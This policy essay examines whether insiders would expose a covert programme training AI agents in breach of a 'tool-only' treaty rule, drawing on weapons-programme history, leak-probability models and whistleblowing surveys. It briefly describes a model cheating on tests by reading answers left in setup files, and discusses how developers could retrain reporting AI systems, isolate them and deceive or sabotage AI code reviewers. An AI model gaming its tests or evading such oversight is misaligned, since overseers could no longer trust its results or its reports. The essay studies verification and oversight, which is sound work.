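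The programme continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Yeltsin's government admitted that it had run until March 1992, and Yeltsin banned it in April. That August, the British and American foreign ministers wrote to their Russian counterpart that parts of it were still running without Yeltsin's knowledge. Russia agreed in September to open the Ministry of Defence's sites, but the talks collapsed in the mid-1990s. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Davis (2014) blames a 1990 concession that made visits reciprocal, which let Russian negotiators ask to see American facilities they knew were off limits and then accuse the United States of hiding something. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

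Exposure ended the military work at Pasechnik's institute and led to the first visits, and Western aid later helped convert Biopreparat's sites to civilian use. But Rotblat had assumed that a few genuine reports would start an international investigation, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate to carry one out. So two governments had to decide how much of their relationship with Moscow to risk.

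### Natanz and South Africa

A public accusation brought faster results in Iran. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named a secret nuclear site at Natanz at a press conference in Washington. The site turned out to be a uranium enrichment plant, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency visited it in February 2003. The agency already had inspectors and a safeguards agreement with Iran, but it was debatable whether Iran had yet broken any rule about Natanz. Iran argued that it had to declare a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived there.

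It is unclear whether insiders deserve the credit for exposing Natanz. The group credited its own sources in Iran, but journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence gave it the information, and American agencies were reportedly already watching the site. If those accounts are right, the group helped to publicise what spies or satellites had already found. That would still be useful, because a state can publish a finding through an outside group without revealing how it got the information.

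No insider made South Africa's nuclear weapons programme public. The public learned that the bombs existed only on 24 March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six and had since dismantled them. He dated the decision to build them to 1974, 19 years earlier. Other governments had been suspicious since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite detected what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1983, may also have given Moscow some inside information. South Africa did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1991, so its weapons workers had no violation of that treaty to report.

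### The programmes nobody exposed

All these cases are known because somebody eventually revealed them, so generalising from them is risky. Suppose ten states each ran a secret programme for 20 years, and insiders exposed four of the programmes after an average of 12 years. The other six would have stayed secret, and a historian who knew only about the four would conclude that insiders always talk and that it takes them about 12 years. If de Klerk had said nothing, South Africa might be one of the missing cases, remembered as a country that came close to building a bomb.

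The same problem exists within the Soviet case, where nearly everything known comes from people who worked for Biopreparat. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the Ministry of Defence had yet spoken truthfully about the military side, which he considered the larger and more important part. Russia has since resumed denying that the offensive programme ever existed, and has made it a crime to reveal information about it.

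Some of the cases missing from the public record would make insiders look more effective. Intelligence agencies may never disclose their best sources, and a government that abandons a plan because it fears informers may leave no trace of it. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind there are. But the known cases probably overrepresent large programmes, which have more people who might talk and more buildings for others to notice. A team of twenty that never travelled and shut down quietly would be much less likely to appear in the record.

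## How much would any one worker know?

The number of people a secret programme employs is a poor guide to how many could expose it. Managers of secret work usually compartmentalize it, dividing the work so that each person learns only what the job requires. Some workers may therefore not know the project's purpose and be unable to report it.

### The calutron operators

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, was heavily compartmentalized. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to estimate that about half a million people worked on the bomb, with employment peaking at 125,310 in 1944. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, employed a couple of thousand people at most. The great majority of workers built and ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and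 Hanford in Washington State. Turnover was high, averaging 20 per cent a month among Hanford's construction workers, so by August 1945 several hundred thousand people had left the project, taking with them whatever they knew.

Most workers knew very little. At Oak Ridge about 10,000 young women operated calutrons, the machines that separated the uranium-235 needed for a bomb from the much more common uranium-238. According to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, administrators gave them no clue what they were making, and several women remembered inquisitive co-workers disappearing from their jobs. They still ran the machines more efficiently than scientists did, partly because they called a supervisor when something went wrong instead of trying to fix it themselves. In 2004 one former operator, Gladys Owens, asked the plant's historian, Ray Smith, to show her what her job had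 been, and told him that she still didn't know.

People still talked about the project. Its official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk and other leaks, about one for every 300 to 400 people hired. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In one case, investigators looked into several Protestant clergymen who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. A stray fact about uranium meant little to a listener who had nothing to connect it with, and the public learned of the bomb only when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

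Compartmentalization was harder to impose on research. According to the Nuclear Museum, the scientists rebelled against it, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted on weekly colloquia because he thought solving difficult problems required open discussion. That openness did not extend outside the laboratory. A covert agent programme would probably divide in a similar way. Its researchers would need to compare results and discuss which behaviour they were rewarding, while technicians could replace failed chips without knowing any of this.

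### Biopreparat's cover stories

The Soviet biological weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed, used false explanations as well as compartmentalization. Zilinskas found that most of its scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work.

Some of the cover stories were partly true. The Soviet Union had a real programme, code-named Problem 5, to defend its population against dangerous germs, and used it to hide Ferment, the programme to develop germ weapons for use against people. If a local official became curious about a Biopreparat institute, the staff would reply that its research was defensive and therefore secret, which explained both the germs and the secrecy.

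Barriers between ministries had a similar effect. The Ministry of Health's anti-plague institutes collected germs in the field, and their researchers had orders to tell Biopreparat and the military about especially virulent strains. But apart from perhaps a few directors, the scientists on Problem 5 did not know about Ferment, the weapons programme they were supplying.

In compulsory briefings, the KGB told staff in the secret weapons laboratories a different story, that the United States was still developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author interviewed had found this a crude appeal to patriotism. Such a story gives workers a reason not to object to the work, but it doesn't hide the work from them.

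Some information leaked through these barriers. Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions, but military scientists told them some of what had been decided, while they were working together or in relaxed moments. Pasechnik, the first defector, never read the memorandum in which Ovchinnikov reportedly urged the Party to develop biological weapons with modern biotechnology. His friends in the Academy of Sciences told him what was in it. Gossip like this increases the number of people who could expose a programme, but much of what they can report is second-hand.

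The managers of a covert agent programme could copy these methods. They might tell engineers that simulated office tasks were for testing a permitted tool, or that the company was building agents only to test its defences against a rival's agents. Whether an engineer would see through the first story depends on how easy agent training is to recognise.

### Which jobs could notice a violation

Different people would also see different violations. Baker and colleagues list some of the employees who would have information about each of three kinds of cheating on an AI agreement. A dash in the table means only that they do not list the job.

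| Job | False declaration about a known project | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Hidden data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers on the project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials and managers who order or coordinate it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specialists who defeat the verifier's monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who manage or set up the computing cluster | – | Yes | Yes |
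| Construction, maintenance and security workers | – | – | Yes |
| Suppliers of chips, energy and equipment | – | – | Yes |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | – | – | Yes |

A hidden data centre has the most potential witnesses, but many of them, like the calutron operators, would not know what their work was for. An electrician might know that a warehouse contains thousands of chips without knowing what they compute. That could still be enough if the agreement requires every large cluster to be declared, because the electrician would only have to report the building.

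The false declaration is more worrying for a tool-only rule. A developer could train an agent in a declared data centre and describe it as a tool, leaving only the researchers, their superiors and anyone who helped deceive the monitoring equipment as likely witnesses.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could show employees the parts of a declaration that concern their own work and ask whether those parts are accurate. An engineer who had never heard of a secret project might notice that the declaration gave the wrong number of chips for her team or left out a training run she remembered, even if she did not understand why the error mattered. The method fails if everyone who sees a given declaration knows about the secret project and is willing to lie, and Baker and colleagues accept that a determined government might arrange this.

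Concealment can also create witnesses, because it may require specialists. Tampering with monitoring devices might require hardware security researchers, and one academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students. A government that built a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work. But a programme that only mislabelled its training runs, in a country where the verifier had installed no devices, would need none of these specialists.

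### How many people know what a model is for

The best public evidence on the number of researchers comes from the contributor lists that developers publish with their models. Baker and colleagues counted the names on the lists for three prominent systems.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

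These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the developers did not define "contributor" consistently. OpenAI's list appears to leave out the Microsoft staff who helped provide its computing infrastructure, and all three lists probably omit people who built the data centres or supplied equipment.

The lists indicate how many people usually work on a frontier model, but a covert programme might need fewer, because these companies had no reason to keep their teams small. A covert programme might also start with a permitted model and need people only for the later agent training. It seems reasonable to consider both a team of 300, about the size of GPT-4's list, and a carefully chosen team of 20.

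### Estimating the chance of a report

If *n* people are informed and each has a probability *p* of reporting in any given year, the chance that at least one reports within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*nt*</sup>.

The hard part is finding *p*. The best-known attempt is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to show that a hoax as large as a faked moon landing would soon come out. He used three secrets that had been exposed:

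- PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013
- the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become available
- misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory

For each case, Grimes estimated how many people were involved and how long the secret lasted. He assumed that the chance of failure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time of exposure, and calculated the smallest *p* consistent with that. This gave about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee and about 245 in a million for the FBI. The table applies the simple formula to both figures and to an illustrative 1 per cent.

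| Each person's yearly chance of reporting | 20 people, 1 year | 20 people, 3 years | 300 people, 1 year | 300 people, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 0.008% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 245 in a million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 7% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Even the larger team is almost perfectly safe from exposure at the lowest figure, but it would probably be exposed within a year at the highest. The formula is therefore of little use without a much better estimate of *p*.

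The lowest figure is almost certainly too low for people who understand a violation. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as knowing about PRISM, although he thought far fewer did, because he wanted an estimate generous to the conspirators. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the true number could have been in the hundreds or even tens. If it was 300, Grimes's method makes *p* a hundred times larger, and a 300-person agent programme would then have about a 12 per cent chance of exposure each year. The earlier calculation for Biopreparat is just as sensitive to how many employees knew the secret.

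Grimes's estimate could instead be too high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and the record of weapons programmes has the same bias. Grimes admits this possibility, but thinks his generous head counts more than make up for it. That is plausible for the NSA, but nobody can check it in general.

Hagen also discusses the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these three secrets were not conspirators. Snowden, Peter Buxtun in the Tuskegee case and Frederic Whitehurst at the FBI laboratory had all discovered what others were doing. Hagen replies that they were still insiders at the institutions involved. The relevant *n* is therefore the number of people in a position to find out, which may be larger than the number who take part but much smaller than the whole staff. For a covert agent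 programme, this group might include an engineer on another project who saw the programme's training jobs on a shared cluster.

Hagen gives good reasons to doubt Grimes's further assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. Little changed until Snowden produced proof. Buxtun tried repeatedly to draw attention to the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, even though its results had appeared in medical journals. A verifier looking for violations would probably act on less evidence than a busy newspaper, but *p* should still include only reports that contain something the verifier can check. Workers who have seen one small part of a project often couldn't provide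 such a report.

Grimes also made a mathematical error. Robbins noticed that in Grimes's curves, the probability that a secret had already come out fell as members of the conspiracy died or left, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this, and his main conclusions survived because they assumed a constant number of people.

A less obvious problem remains in the corrected equation, and in a later version of the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Grimes calculates the probability of at least one leak in a year, which can never exceed 1, and then treats it as the average number of leaks a year. As a result, the equation never gives a secret more than a 63 per cent chance of coming out in its first year, however many people know it. For 300 people with a *p* of 1 per cent, it gives 61 per cent instead of 95. Doing the same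 calculation month by month gives 93 per cent, although nothing about the people has changed. The problem hardly matters for a few hundred people and a *p* of 4 in a million, but it is a good reason to use the simpler formula here.

### When colleagues keep quiet together

The formula assumes independence, which is especially unrealistic for colleagues who have passed the same vetting and heard the same briefings. The Manhattan Project's official history attributes its security largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, motives that nearly everyone on the project shared. The calutron operators also shared a deterrent, because they could see what happened to people who asked questions.

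Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a project's staff are all too loyal or frightened ever to report, and a 50 per cent chance that each has a 2 per cent yearly probability of reporting. The average *p* is still 1 per cent. But for 300 people, the chance of a report in the first year falls from 95 per cent to 50 per cent. Further years add almost nothing, because if nobody has reported by then, the staff are almost certainly the kind who never would. For 20 people, the first-year chance falls only from 18 per cent to 17 per cent. Shared loyalty therefore makes the most difference in large programmes, which would otherwise be very likely to leak.

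Dependence can also help a verifier. Grimes suggests that if conspirators began to disappear, the others might panic and become more likely to talk. Colleagues may also act together. A group of Black professionals, including Bill Jenkins, a Public Health Service employee, wrote an editorial denouncing the Tuskegee study and sent it to two national newspapers, but neither acted on it. A joint report should be more credible than a lone one, but it still counts as only one report in the formula.

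### When AI systems do the research

Automation could reduce *n* more than any security department could. Scher thinks AI systems may take over most AI research. If that shrank a programme from 300 informed people to 20, each person's yearly *p* would have to rise from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent to keep the verifier's chance of a report at 95 per cent.

Baker and colleagues expect a secret project to still need some people even if AI systems can do all the engineering. Someone has to lead the organisation, build and maintain the data centres, and perhaps oversee the finished systems. But the leaders would have chosen to break the agreement, and the builders might not know what the machines were for. A whistleblower programme would depend most on the researchers and engineers who understand the work but did not decide to do it, and automation would remove many of them.

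In principle, the AI systems that replaced human workers could do the reporting. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. They acknowledge that people could remove this behaviour or leave it out, but argue that those people would be potential whistleblowers.

AI systems that could report a secret project may add very few witnesses. A handful of trusted engineers could probably retrain the system not to report, and they could keep it on a network with no outside connection so that it couldn't send a report even if it tried. They would also control what it saw, and could give each copy one narrow task and a harmless explanation for it. This would compartmentalize the work without the gossip that undermined compartmentalization at Biopreparat. A thousand copies of one model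 would not be a thousand independent witnesses, because they would share the same training and a change that stopped one from reporting would probably stop them all.

It may be more practical to inspect what AI systems do than to rely on them to report it. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. He proposes, for example, that an AI reviewer check all the code at declared high-risk organisations and pass on only findings about compliance. Inspectors would need to make sure that the review took place every time, that nobody could trick the reviewer, and that the reviewer was not sabotaging the process. Like other technical checks, such a review would miss an agent trained on undeclared machines.

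## Would an employee recognise forbidden agent training?

Some employees of a covert agent programme would see the training itself, including the tasks, the scores and the model's attempts. Even they might not realise that the training broke a tool-only rule, because developers use nearly the same training to improve products that such a rule could permit.

### How training an assistant also trains an agent

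Suppose a company wants its coding assistant to repair software more reliably. Its engineers take an old version of a program with a known fault, along with tests that fail because of it. They put a copy of the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tell the model to fix the fault. The model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it ends its attempt. The tests then run automatically and produce a score.

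The model attempts the same task many times, and the training algorithm compares the scores. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, gives the usual formula. If attempt *i* scores *r<sub>i</sub>*, its "advantage" is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

If 8 of 32 attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the task and the engineers discard it.

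In a browsing task, the model searches, opens pages and submits an answer for grading. In a research task, it might have to make a small language model train faster. In most of these tasks no person helps during the attempt, and the score depends mainly on the outcome, so the model learns to finish a job without help, for example by recovering from its own errors. This training gives customers an assistant that makes better repairs and the developer a model that needs less supervision.

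These habits carry over to new tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the largest K2-Horizon model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 37.8 to 46.1 per cent, although none of the training tasks were related to that test. The skills involved were not very different, since the model's training on office tasks also used a command line. But the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes gains in mathematics and general reasoning after training on coding tasks. A developer that trains only for coding may therefore get a more general agent than it intended.

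### An ordinary job in 2026

This kind of training is now routine. Xiaomi assembled about 320,000 agent tasks: 120,000 in coding, 150,000 in web search and 50,000 in general tool use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, includes a coding stage with about 4,000 tasks, each taking tens to hundreds of actions per attempt. *1D-Bench* (2026) lists three well-known Chinese models whose developers trained them on agent tasks (GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3). *MLExpert* (2026) extends the approach to machine-learning engineering.

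Most people in the field could probably recognise agent training today, because engineers do it openly and call it "agentic". Xiaomi's report separates it from training on questions that the model answers in one go. Recognising it would be harder after a ban, because a developer could drop the word "agentic" and describe the same work as improving a permitted assistant. Employees who had done such work for years would have little reason to find it suspicious.

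### Four employees

An engineer who builds a test environment for code may believe that the company will use it to check a permitted assistant before release, when it is really for training an agent. The example environment in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains a set of software tests and a standard interface that connects directly to training software. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research group Epoch AI, explain that one environment can be used for reinforcement learning, for testing or for producing examples that a model imitates. Firms that sell environments don't always know which use their customers intend. To recognise forbidden training, the engineer would need to know whether the results ever change a model. Even if they don't at first, a developer can save the successful attempts from a test and train on them later.

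A second employee grades long tasks by reading a record of everything the model did. This could be a safety check. When an AI judge reviewed 500 runs that K2-Horizon's largest model had passed, it flagged 24 as cheating, for example by reading an answer left in the setup files, and a human grader might look for the same thing. But the marks could also be rewards for training an agent. The grader can see the marking scheme. If the model loses marks for stopping to ask for a person's approval, training on those marks would teach it to act alone. But the grader probably can't see whether anyone uses the marks for training.

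The third extends a model's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job it has to condense what has happened so far. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the model writes a summary when it nears the limit and continues from that summary and its most recent steps. *RECAP* (2026) notes that recent work trains models to write these summaries based on whether the whole task succeeds. A company might want this for a chatbot that remembers a long conversation, or for an agent that works unattended for days. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) described a coding model that could use the method to work over millions of tokens, the pieces of words that models process. The product is probably an assistant if a person speaks between one summary and the next, and probably an agent if the record is almost entirely the model's own actions. This engineer could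 check the training data without asking anyone, although a colleague might later use the finished method on different data.

The fourth employee runs training on web tasks and has the fullest view. The model practises on copies of real websites, perhaps by finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. The engineer may also randomise the names of the model's tools so that it does not depend on one interface, as K2-Horizon's developers did for search. This would help a narrow booking tool, because websites change, but it would also help an agent meant to work anywhere. Whether the training is forbidden therefore depends on what happens to the model afterwards. K2-Horizon's developers trained five separate specialists, in search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and then merged them into one model in a few minutes. An engineer who had trained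 only the search specialist could honestly describe it as narrow and never learn of the merger.

Only the memory engineer can tell whether the agent training is forbidden by using material they already have. The other three would have to ask colleagues about work outside their own jobs, which compartmentalization discourages and which might attract attention.

### Where could a rule draw the line?

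Published definitions of agents would give an employee limited help in recognising forbidden training. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes two from leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasises models that direct their own processes and tool use. Many coding assistants would meet both definitions.

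Researchers often treat agency as a matter of degree. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agent products, looked for systems that work without precise instructions, affect the world directly and pursue a goal, all to a significant degree. Its next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), required every system to meet several criteria, including autonomy, complex goals and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a range from specialised agents to general-purpose ones. These descriptions suit finished products that anyone can try, but an employee who sees only one stage of training would have to guess what the finished product will be.

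| Where the rule draws the line | What an employee would need to know | Could one employee apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much the finished system will do without approval | Rarely |
| Generality | All the skills in the final model | Only someone who sees the whole project |
| Length of task | How many steps or hours each attempt takes | Usually, if they can see the training records |
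| Training method | Whether training rewards many-step action | Usually, if they work on the training |
| Intended use | What the managers plan to do | Only by trusting what managers say |

Autonomy is closest to what a tool-only rule is meant to restrict, but users often choose how much to allow after training has finished. According to The Decoder, new users of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, so the same model is closely supervised in some sessions and hardly at all in others.

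People measure task length in different ways, although it looks more objective. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures human working time, so an engineer watching the model would see a different number. Counting steps can also mislead, because better agents may need fewer of them. K2-Horizon's largest model averaged 43.6 turns per attempt on Terminal-Bench before its final stages of training and 24.9 afterwards, while its pass rate nearly doubled.

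A rule about training methods would be the easiest for engineers to apply, but it would ban some narrow tools and miss some agents. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in a sandbox improved software engineering even though none of the training tasks were agent tasks. A rule that covered only reinforcement learning would miss some agent training. K2-Horizon's developers, for example, also added records of agents at work to an earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text.

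*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most detailed draft restrictions. They cover better methods for training general-purpose systems if these would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence, but permit research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities. An international body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" work, and could change both definitions as the technology changed. An employee would find this test difficult to apply because it depends on the work's effects. The engineer training a model on web tasks could truthfully say that travel booking is a specific application, but might not know whether the training had also improved the model's general abilities. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research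 are inherently hard to predict.

### Why unclear rules produce silence and false alarms

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 per cent of AI projects break a tool-only rule. A warning sign, such as training on long tasks, appears in 90 per cent of those projects but also in half of the lawful ones. An employee who sees the sign and knows nothing else should put the chance of a violation at only about 3.5 per cent. If a clearer rule gave employees a sign that still appeared in 90 per cent of violating projects but in only 5 per cent of lawful ones, the chance would rise to about 27 per cent. An employee's ability to recognise a violation therefore depends heavily on how many lawful projects show the same sign.

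People will respond differently to a 3.5 per cent chance that their suspicion is right. A cautious engineer may decide that it does not justify risking a career, especially when a manager has a believable innocent explanation, and will stay silent even when the suspicion is right. A colleague who is very worried about agents may report the same suspicion, and will usually be wrong. An unclear rule can therefore produce both silence and mistaken reports in the same office. Each false alarm takes investigators' time and may make the next person more hesitant to report. Legal protection for reasonable mistakes reduces the personal risk of reporting, but it doesn't help anyone recognise a violation.

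### Making violations easier to recognise

One remedy is a bright-line proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for agency. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. An engineer can estimate the number of operations without deciding what an agent is, but it is a poor guide to agency. One of the smaller K2-Horizon models has about 3.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), excluding those that convert text to and from numbers. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining it on 22 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, half the prohibited level. It still solved 65.6 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults. A limit on the number of unsupervised steps in training would fit a tool-only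 rule better, but it would also restrict harmless tools and encourage developers to stay just below the limit.

Employees might find it easier to tell whether a project is registered than whether it is forbidden. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with the verifier in advance, mainly to prevent accidental violations. Under a tool-only rule, the verifier could require registration for all many-step training, permitted or not. An employee could then report an unregistered project, and the verifier could decide later whether the system was too autonomous or too general. This would create paperwork for a large share of the industry, and a developer could still register a project under a false description.

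The verifier could help with that problem by publishing examples like the four above and explaining which facts would make each one lawful or forbidden. Scher also recommends teaching researchers the rules and how to report violations. However, the examples would need frequent revision, and they would show a cheating developer which facts to hide from its staff.

An advice line could help with cases that the examples don't cover. The draft treaty would have its research body answer questions from researchers and organisations about where the boundaries lie, a role it compares to that of the US agency that decides such questions about nuclear secrets. It would also have governments set up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident, which would let someone raise a problem without accusing an employer of cheating. But an employee may have to reveal trade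 secrets to ask a useful question, and in a small team the details could identify who asked. The adviser would also hear only what the caller knew, so the engineer training the search specialist might describe the work accurately and be told it was lawful, even if the merger was about to happen.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff check the company's declaration against their own work, which would spare them from interpreting the rule. This works best if the declaration covers the questions that the four employees could not answer. "We are improving a productivity assistant" is too vague for anyone to contradict. A declaration that nobody trains on the graders' marks, or that the search model will never be merged with another, is specific enough for somebody in the company to notice if it is false. Such detail would expose commercial secrets to more staff, so companies would probably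 resist it.

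## What predicts whether employees report wrongdoing?

An engineer who recognises forbidden agent training still has to decide whether to report it. No one has been able to study that decision under a tool-only rule, but researchers have studied for decades why some employees report fraud, waste and danger at work while others keep quiet. Their evidence suggests that people care at least as much about whether a report will achieve anything as about how it might harm them.

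### From noticing to reporting

In the 1980s the American management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli set out what became the standard account of how employees decide whether to report wrongdoing. Employees first have to notice something and recognise it as wrong. They then judge whether it is serious enough to need action and whether they are responsible for acting. If so, they choose whom to tell and weigh the good a report might do against the harm it might bring them.

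The process can end at any of these points. An engineer might recognise agent training but assume that the company's lawyers have approved it, or that a more senior colleague will speak up. Studies of bystanders in emergencies have found that people are often less likely to help when others are present, and something similar could happen in a large AI team. In that case, each person's probability of reporting, *p*, would fall as the number of informed people, *n*, rose, and large programmes would be less likely to be exposed than the simple formula implies.

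### Intentions are easier to predict than actions

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, such as support from a supervisor and willingness to report. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing all correlated more strongly with intending to report than with actually reporting.

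This finding is about prediction, although it is often taken to mean that people fail to do what they promise. A factor that looks important in a questionnaire may matter less in a real case. One likely reason is that people who describe their values and intentions in the same sitting tend to give consistent answers, while a real decision also depends on things no questionnaire covers, such as a sick child or a helpful manager.

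How often people break such promises is much less certain. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that studies keep raising the concern that intentions do not predict whistleblowing, but that researchers had made little progress on the problem since 2005. So there is no reliable way to convert the high percentages in the 1958 poll into a value for *p*.

Employees may also leave concerns out of questionnaires. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) describes a consulting firm whose staff filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20 to 41 per cent of 44 sessions, depending on how high a rating counted as favourable, an employee gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantial concern about the same themes. Even in the interviews, employees softened and limited their criticism depending on how legitimate they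 thought the exercise was. The study covered one firm, and its staff were not exposing crimes, but it suggests that a verifier who relied on questionnaires would miss things that the same people might mention in conversation.

### How many people report, and what happens to them

Some of the best figures on actual reporting come from the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. Its *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares the board's surveys of 13,432 federal employees in 1992 and about 42,000 in 2010.

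| Group | Answer | 1992 (%) | 2010 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Saw or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the past year | 17.7 | 11.1 |
| Those who saw it | Did not report it | 39.8 | 35.0 |
| Those who saw it | Told their immediate supervisor | 35.9 | 33.4 |
| Those who saw it | Told a higher-level supervisor | 20.2 | 19.9 |
| Those who reported | Became known as the source | 53.1 | 42.5 |
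| Those known as the source | Experienced reprisal or a threat of it | 36.9 | 36.2 |

In an earlier survey, from 1983, 69 per cent of US federal employees who knew of misconduct did not report it, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Part of the later rise in reporting may come from the survey wording, because the 1992 and 2010 surveys listed telling a friend or co-worker as a way of reporting.

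About 36 per cent of known sources experienced a reprisal or a threat. If nobody else did, that is about 15 per cent of everyone who reported in 2010. The most common answer from known sources, at 44 per cent, was that nothing happened to them, and only 7 per cent said that managers gave them credit. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) found a similar pattern in a 1980 survey, in which 55 per cent said that nothing happened and about 11 per cent received credit.

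These figures could understate the worst outcomes, because the survey went to current employees and so missed anyone who had lost a job for good. (A few respondents did say they had been fired, which puzzled the Board.) The figures could also overstate retaliation, since a manager may have had other reasons for a poor appraisal. No one checked whether the wrongdoing was real. *The Sound of Silence*, a research review by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, says the line between whistleblowing and blowing something out of proportion is often thin, and assumes that the complaints it discusses are justified.

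The Board also asked inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, what they would advise someone they cared about who was considering a disclosure to one of their offices. Many of the 24 offices that replied would encourage it, but most warned of the possible consequences.

### Managers usually hear first

Federal employees who reported wrongdoing mostly told their own managers, and very few told anyone outside their agency. In 2010, at most 6.2 per cent of those who saw wrongdoing told Congress, law enforcement, the Government Accountability Office, the press, an advocacy group or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives disclosures from federal employees. That figure is the sum of the shares for each recipient, so it double-counts anyone who told more than one. The share who told their agency's inspector general was 5.1 per cent.

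Other evidence supports this. According to *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter from the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), about three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US financial markets regulator in fiscal 2021 had first raised their concerns internally. That figure excludes people who told a manager and then gave up, because it covers only those who eventually reported externally and succeeded. In most of the cases AIWI has collected from AI and technology companies, people also raised their concerns internally first and reported externally after that failed.

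The 6.2 per cent is a useful check on *p* because it covers one year and only people who thought they had seen wrongdoing. If 20 people knew of a violation and each independently had a 6 per cent chance of reporting it outside, the chance of at least one outside report within a year would be about 71 per cent. With the 1 per cent assumed earlier, the chance was 18 per cent.

The 6 per cent figure is probably much too high for a covert agent programme. The wrongdoing federal employees saw was most often waste in a badly managed programme, and disclosing waste is far less dangerous than exposing a state secret. Their agencies also had not hired them for their ability to keep quiet. The figure seems more relevant to a case where an ordinary company in a democracy breaks the rule and keeps its usual staff.

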